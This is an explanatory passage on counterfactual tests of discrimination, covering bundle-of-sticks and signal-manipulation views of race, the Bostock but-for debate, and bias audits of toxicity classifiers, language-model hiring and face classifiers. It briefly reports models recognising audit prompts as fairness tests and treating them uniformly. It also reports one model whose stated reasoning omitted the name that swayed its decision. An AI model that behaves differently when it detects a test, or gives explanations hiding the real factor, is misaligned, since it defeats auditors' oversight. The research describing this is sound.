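*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements, some of which can change. A researcher can vary a cue such as a name, or study how an element such as skin tone matters among people of the same race. Slides on the paper, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), give surnames as an example of an element closely associated with race. About 90% of Americans called Washington are black, and 98% of those called Yoder are white. The slides also cite research on Latin America and the Caribbean which found that skin tone explains more of the economic differences between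 people than racial categories do in Haiti, but less in Guatemala.

Testing components separately can give more precise results, but those results may not add up to an effect of race. Suppose a model deducts ten points from any applicant whose surname or neighbourhood is associated with a minority. For an applicant with both, changing only one makes no difference, but changing both adds ten points. If the model instead deducts the points only from applicants with both, changing either one adds ten points. Summing the two results would suggest an effect of 20, although changing both still adds only ten.

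Kohler-Hausmann's deeper objection is that the metaphor suggests one can change a stick without changing what the rest of the bundle means. This may not be true if the elements and their arrangement give race its meaning.

### Changing a signal without changing the person

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, makes a different criticism of Sen and Wasow, who call a name on an application part of race. Their view doesn't explain why researchers choose particular names, which are useful because they signal the applicant's race to an employer.

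Let C be a category such as race, S a signal of it, and Y a decision. The tester changes S from its usual value under one value of C to its usual value under another, then observes Y, while the person's actual C stays the same.

Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Society values an original more than an almost identical forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the difference in price, but an experimenter can describe an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity can be social and still differ from how a painting is labelled. Weinberger argues that race can likewise be socially constructed without being identical to the signs by which people recognise it.

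A tester can sometimes look for racial bias without altering anyone's appearance. One study of police stops compared racial disparities in daylight stops with those after dark, when officers find it harder to see who is driving. If race influences whom they stop, the disparity should be larger in daylight.

Signal tests become harder as the number of signals grows. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a performance in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. People may judge a smile differently in a man, so this reaction doesn't establish that Clinton's sex hadn't hurt her. Changing the smile as well would raise the same question about every other gesture.

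Weinberger concludes that some questions about race or sex have no clear causal answer, especially when almost any behaviour could be a signal. His method also can't separate the effects of race from those of class. A form with a few fields is a much easier case, but the test still fails if the tester changes one signal while others reveal the person's original group.

*Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often fail. Weinberger thinks giving up causal claims entirely would cause serious problems. An employer may legally reject an applicant out of simple dislike, but not because of race, so applying the law requires a way to tell the two reasons apart.

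### What *Bostock* kept the same

American courts often ask whether something was a "but for" cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. An outcome can have several such causes. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal, avoiding either mistake might have prevented the accident. Pearl's account of discrimination draws on a legal comparison of this kind, and Phenomenal World (2019) notes that he cites the "everything else had been the same" passage from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*.

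The Supreme Court applied the test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Gerald Bostock lost his job with a county in Georgia after joining a gay softball league. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate because of sex, and the Court decided by six votes to three that this protects gay and transgender workers.

The majority compared a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing. Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that this comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex. He would compare the man with a woman who is attracted to women. If the employer fires both, changing sex makes no difference.

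Both comparisons flip an attribute, but they start from different descriptions of the same person. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a spouse of the same sex and accepts everyone else. The table shows what happens when a tester changes the sex of a man married to a man.

| Fields in the record | After the flip | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, sex of spouse | Woman married to a man | rejected, then accepted |
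| Sex, same-sex or opposite-sex spouse | Woman married to a woman | rejected both times |

The flip rate among married people is 100% with the first coding and 0% with the second, because under the first, changing a person's sex also turns every opposite-sex couple into a same-sex one. The model treats each real applicant the same way under both codings. "Everything else the same" is therefore an incomplete instruction, even for a record with two fields.

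The majority answered that an employer who fires gay men and lesbians alike discriminates twice, once against a man and once against a woman. It also rejected the argument that an employer could avoid liability by not learning applicants' sex, using the example of a form with a single box for applicants who are black or Catholic. An employer who rejected everyone who ticked the box would break the law without knowing anyone's race or religion. Changing a separate race field would also fail to detect this kind of rule.

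Critics of the Court's reasoning say the but-for test can't choose between the two comparisons. Weinberger describes an argument by Robin Dembroff, Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman that the choice depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex, and on why the law protects sex. Weinberger agrees with them about this case, although he defends causal tests elsewhere. In 2022, Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann criticised the but-for reasoning in *Bostock* itself. Someone who accepts this criticism can still support the result, for example by arguing that the expectation that men will marry women is part of what sex means socially.

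Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that a worker can also succeed under Title VII without meeting the but-for test, by showing that sex was a motivating factor in the decision, even if other factors contributed to it.

### Stating what changes and when

A tester should say whether the test changes a recorded field, a signal, a decision-maker's perception or a person's social position, and when the change happens. The test report should also list what stays fixed and explain why.

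Suppose an employer's model adds an applicant's exam mark to an interviewer's rating, deducts five points if the applicant attended a women's college, and accepts anyone who scores at least 72. One woman who attended a women's college has an exam mark of 58 and a rating of 12, so her score is 65. Suppose also that the interviewer would have given a man with the same answers a rating of 15.

| What changes | When | Score | Decision |
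|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex | At scoring | 65 | rejected |
| Recorded sex and the women's college | At scoring | 70 | rejected |
| Those entries and the interviewer's perception | Before the interview | 73 | accepted |
| Social position | From birth | depends on the causal model | unknown |

A tester who can run the model can do the first two tests directly. The third needs new interviews or an estimate of the interviewer's bias, and covers the employer's whole process rather than just the model. The fourth also includes her schooling and exam mark, but needs a causal model and a decision about what counts as part of sex itself.

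The right test depends on whose conduct is being judged. A company that supplied only the model might reasonably be held responsible for the five-point deduction but not for the interviewer's rating. The employer used both, so the third test is the better check on its hiring decision. Before choosing the fourth test, the tester has to settle the moral and legal question of whether the employer should also compensate for unequal schooling.

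## Changing names, words and faces: tests of language and image models

Text and images have no column for race or sex, so the tester has to change a word, a name or part of a picture. Such an edit can leave traces of the original group or change more than the tester intended. It can also produce text that nobody would write, and the model's prediction is then again an extrapolation.

### Swapping identity words

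Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

Their test starts with a list of identity words. For each pair of words on the list, the tester replaces every occurrence of one with the other. If Φ(x) is the set of comments that these swaps produce from comment x, then

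gap(x) = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x).

The classifier scored the same sentence 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". If the list held only these five words, the gap for "Some people are gay" would be (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94)/4 = 0.78. With 35 identity words, the average gap for real non-toxic comments was 0.14. Despite the article's title, this test is closer to an attribute flip than to counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, because only the identity word changes.

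Changing only that word often isn't enough. If the list contains "husband" and "wife" but no pronouns, "My husband forgot his keys" becomes "My wife forgot his keys", where "his" now refers to somebody else. Adding pronouns to the list creates another problem, because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, point out that these tests depend heavily on the quality and coverage of the word list. They look for missing pairs using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers.

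Other words in a sentence may also depend on the identity word. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church", whose Jewish counterpart is "Jews go to temple". Swapping only the identity word produces "Jews go to church", the same kind of mismatch as a record of a female "husband". Swapping a word that has several meanings can produce nonsense, as when "Drive straight home" becomes "Drive gay home". Garg and colleagues therefore measured the gap only on comments of at most ten words, where a swap is more likely to make sense, so the result may not hold for longer comments.

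### When the two answers should differ

Even a fluent swap can change the correct answer. The sentence "American women won the right to vote nationwide in 1920" is true, but it becomes false if "women" is changed to "men", so a fact-checking model should give different answers for the two versions. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example for toxicity is the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because people often use the first as an insult but not the second. A tester who counts different scores for this pair as a failure penalizes the model for detecting the insult.

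To avoid most of these pairs, Garg and colleagues concentrated on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. Most versions of a harmless comment with other identity words should also be harmless, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic because of the group it mentions. But changing the identity word can still turn a harmless comment about "black power" into a toxic one about "white power".

Training a model to ignore identity words can make it miss toxic comments. One of the researchers' methods penalises the model during training whenever swapping an identity word changes its score. At the strongest setting, this cut the average score gap on non-toxic comments from 0.14 to 0.002. But among comments containing identity words, the new model missed 83 toxic ones that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The new model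 also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

A simpler method replaces every identity word on the list with the same placeholder. The gap for those words is then always zero, just as the flip rate is always zero when the sex column is deleted. For 12 identity words left off the list, the gap was 0.090, almost the same as the original model's 0.091. The placeholder model also gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same incorrect score of 0.61.

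### Names on résumés

Most audits of hiring models change a name instead of an identity word. They copy a field experiment on human employers, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and one of each pair had an African American-sounding name. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the names to change how employers perceived an applicant's race, and made no claim about what the applicant's life would have been like in another group.

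To choose the names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names much more common in one group than the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped those that people didn't connect with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome failed this check, although both were distinctively African American in the birth records.

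Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African American-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is about what eight more years of experience would add to the callback rate. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African American-sounding names, an increase that could be due to chance.

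Changing a name rarely makes a record contradict itself, because almost anyone can have almost any name. But it can be hard to know what a name conveys. An employer who sees "Lakisha" may infer something about social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing each name's callback rate with the average education of mothers who chose it, taken from birth certificates, and found little relationship. This suggests that class signals had little effect on callbacks for the names on their list, but names on another list may signal class more strongly.

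Names can also reveal age, so a tester who compares a name popular among older white women with one popular among younger black women changes both age and race. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) searched North Carolina's voter register for names to represent age groups, sexes and races. They considered a name only if 90% of the voters who had it belonged to the group, and they tried to hold the other characteristics constant when they picked names for each group.

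### Recent audits of language models

With a language model, the tester can submit the same résumé under both names, which Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't do with an employer. But these audits have produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several earlier audits. In one, advice was least favourable for names associated with black women. In another, with more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female names.

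Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting each candidate to a phone screen. The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap favours white names, and the last column gives the flip rate, calculated from the counts in the article.

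| Model | Released | Gap in callback rate (points) | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

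GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large American employers. All the later models either favoured black names or showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the comparison.

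The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-oss-120b changed its decision for more than one pair in nine, but the changes favoured each group almost equally often. The model might respond to individual names for reasons unrelated to race, or its answers might vary from one run to the next. Swapping one white name for another would show how many changes to expect when race stays the same.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a second audit, also included this kind of control. It sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests described 12 job applicants, 12 borrowers and 12 emergency patients, each under 40 different names. The models rated these people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in sets of four. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models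 favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when ranking applicants together.

Vohra and Ravikiran didn't find this reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated candidates with black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. They shortlisted candidates with black names 0.2 percentage points less often, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

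Such a narrow interval suggests that the models gave most of the 12 applicants the same decision under nearly every name. If few applicants were close to a model's cut-off, a small preference would rarely change a decision. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job postings, which probably produced more borderline cases. This may help explain why they detected gaps.

When the models ranked sets of four applications that were identical except for the names, they ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Equal ranks for otherwise identical applications are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants, whose records differ.

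For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran also built sets in which the four applications varied in quality. Across many sets, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single set contained a matched pair, but they could still estimate the average effect of race from all the sets. After they added more hiring sets, the results ruled out an average penalty for black names of more than 0.052 places. The lending and triage results weren't precise enough to rule out a penalty of the size reported in the charity study. Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as the largest estimated effect of race or sex.

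### Adding realistic detail

Short test prompts leave out much of the information a hiring model would receive in actual use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real résumés and instructed every model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open models showed gaps between groups of no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt.

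When the prompt included details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone in that last test, so Karvonen and Marks replaced it with an earlier version. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black or female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

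A stricter standard moves the cut-off. As with the lender's scores, this can change how many people are close enough to it for a small preference to affect the decision, which may explain part of the result. A model that passes with one prompt can fail with another, so the tester should use the prompt that the employer will use.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a person reading a single explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the name had affected the decision.

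*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models to set mortgage interest rates for applicants whose race the prompt stated. Differences by race were generally smaller and less frequent when the prompt included more financial information. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advertisement can change whether a model favours or penalises non-white candidates. Some models favoured them when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it emphasised cultural fit.

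### Labels, names and indirect cues

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared ways of signalling a user's race in 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They used an explicit label, a first name, an earlier conversation or African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many black Americans speak. They also asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models answered "black" when the cue was meant to signal a black user. The ranges for names cover three name lists.

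| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

If a name swap doesn't change a model's answers, the model may treat the groups equally, or it may not have connected the name with race. Asking the model to guess the person's race only partly distinguishes these cases. A third model, OLMo2-7B, never identified the dialect's users as black, yet the dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. This is probably because dialect changes the wording of the whole request, and a model can respond to wording without inferring anyone's race.

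The choice of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much each cue changed the answer to each question. The changes for black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the cue was the same, while the changes for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different cues. In eight of nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue favoured black users while another favoured white users, by more than chance would explain. An audit that used a single cue would have disagreed with most cues about which group was favoured in 32% of cases for race and 23% for sex.

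Weeber and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 10.5 million responses from seven models. They looked for differences by age, sex and race on eight tasks, which gave 24 comparisons for each way of revealing the characteristic. They found significant differences in 20 comparisons when the user stated the characteristic, nine with real conversation histories, and only one when the system prompt (the background instructions to the model) gave the user's name. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) also reports less net bias in most models when names replace explicit labels.

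Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an unprompted "I am a woman" as a request to tailor its answer, so the large effect of labels doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden preference. Labels are useful for checking whether a model can respond to a characteristic at all, but few résumés contain them. Names and other details that appear on real résumés are more relevant for estimating how a hiring model treats applicants.

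Indirect details can convey more than the attribute being tested. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaces labels and names with characteristics, such as wrinkles to suggest age. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. They compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, with Georgetown and Emory, mostly white universities in the same cities. The models favoured candidates from the black colleges, but a college also signals prestige and areas of study. Bertrand and Mullainathan had avoided affiliations with minority groups for similar reasons.

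To investigate whether race was involved, Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Using a separate set of examples, they found the direction, u, that best separated the average list for black people from the average for white people. They then moved every list v to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

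This leaves the rest of v unchanged. The change greatly reduced the black colleges' advantage, even though the examples contained no alumni networks. That supports the view that the models were using the college as a sign of race, though it doesn't rule out a separate effect of prestige.

### Editing faces

To test an image classifier, the tester needs two pictures of the same person that differ only in sex or skin tone. The second picture can't be a photograph, so the tester has to make it with an image generator. The generator was trained on photographs in which sex correlates with hair, make-up and clothes, so changing the person's sex may change these too. Changing skin tone may also change the lighting or background. If the classifier's prediction then changes, any of these differences could be the cause.

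In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) changed the apparent sex of 720 faces from the photograph collection CelebA and 632 from another, LFW. They used InstructPix2Pix, a generator that edits a picture according to a written instruction, and named the edited sets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. The edits were supposed to change features such as facial hair, the jawline and the Adam's apple, and leave everything else alone.

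Five people then judged each pair against a list of nine such features. The generator tended to remove make-up when it made a woman look male, so Jung and colleagues added make-up to the list of permitted changes, although it isn't a sex characteristic. Otherwise, they would have had to discard many of the images of women. But a classifier that relies on make-up may then change its prediction only because the make-up was removed.

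Only pairs that at least three of the five judges approved stayed in the data, which left 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Five other people checked these and agreed that the sex had changed correctly in 97% of the CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs, and that hair colour and smiles had stayed the same in about 96% and 94%. The pairs are therefore fairly reliable, but they come from the quarter or third of faces that the generator could edit well, and other faces might give different results.

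Jung and colleagues used the pairs to compare an individual measure, the flip rate, with a group measure. For the group measure, they took people with the same true label, such as blond hair, and calculated how much the share who received a given prediction differed between men and women. They reported the largest such difference. The CelebA classifiers predicted blond hair and the LFW classifiers predicted smiling.

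| Training | CelebA: flip rate | CelebA: group gap (points) | LFW: flip rate | LFW: group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.3% | 47.1 | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Similar outputs for both faces in a pair | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| Also less reliance on hair length | 4.4% | 13.2 | 7.9% | 1.9 |

Training a classifier to treat both faces in a pair alike reduced the flip rate but slightly increased the gap between men and women. Jung and colleagues attribute the increase to hair length, which differs between men and women in the photographs but isn't changed by the edits. A classifier that stops using the jawline can use hair length instead, and testing it on the edited pairs won't show this. When the researchers changed only hair length in CelebA pictures, the standard classifier's prediction changed in 15% of cases, and that of the classifier trained on pairs changed in 20%.

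The paper's own method, in the last row, uses the standard classifier as a teacher. For each pair, it averages the teacher's internal values for the two faces and trains the new classifier to match that average for both faces. Changing hair length then altered only 11% of predictions, and the group gap shrank considerably, but accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

The classifier in the second row of the table resembles the lender's Model 1, which never uses the applicant's group but still rejects most of group 1 through a proxy. The result also depends on the decision to leave hair length unchanged. Someone who considers long hair part of the social meaning of being a woman would change it along with the face, and this classifier would then probably do worse on the individual test as well.

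### Checking the pairs

Before using a pair, the tester should ask people who don't know the purpose of the test which group each version suggests and what else has changed. Raters' judgments may not match what a model detects, so it also helps to ask the model, as Tonneau and colleagues did.

Software can do some of the routine checking. For text, it can list every word that differs between the two versions and search for leftover pronouns. It can also compare the versions' length and reading level, which varied considerably between the cues that Tonneau and colleagues tested. For faces, separate classifiers can check whether hair, make-up or expression has changed, and the tester can measure how much the background differs.

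The tester should also check the whole collection of pairs. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, a sampling mistake gave the black names weaker applications, so rewording the instructions appeared to lower their ratings by 0.32 points compared with white names. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was only 0.01.

One name per group is never enough, because each name has associations of its own. Suppose the callback rates of individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of σ, and the tester uses m names in each group. Even with an unlimited number of résumés, the gap between the two groups has a standard error of

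σ√(2/m).

If σ is 2 percentage points, five names per group give a 95% margin of about 2.5 points, and 50 per group reduce it to 0.8. Adding résumés without adding names doesn't reduce this margin. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, leaving out any one of the 40 names changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations, but a tester can't know in advance that individual names will matter so little.

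The last check is to make an unrelated edit and calculate the flip rate again. The tester replaces a name with another from the same group, changes a hobby, or asks the image generator to recolour a shirt. Like matching people within the same group, this gives a baseline for judging the changes that follow a swap of race or sex.

If neither edit changes anything, the test may be too weak to detect a disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by adding disparities of known size to their triage rankings. When they added a gap of 0.50 places, they measured 0.48, but they couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.
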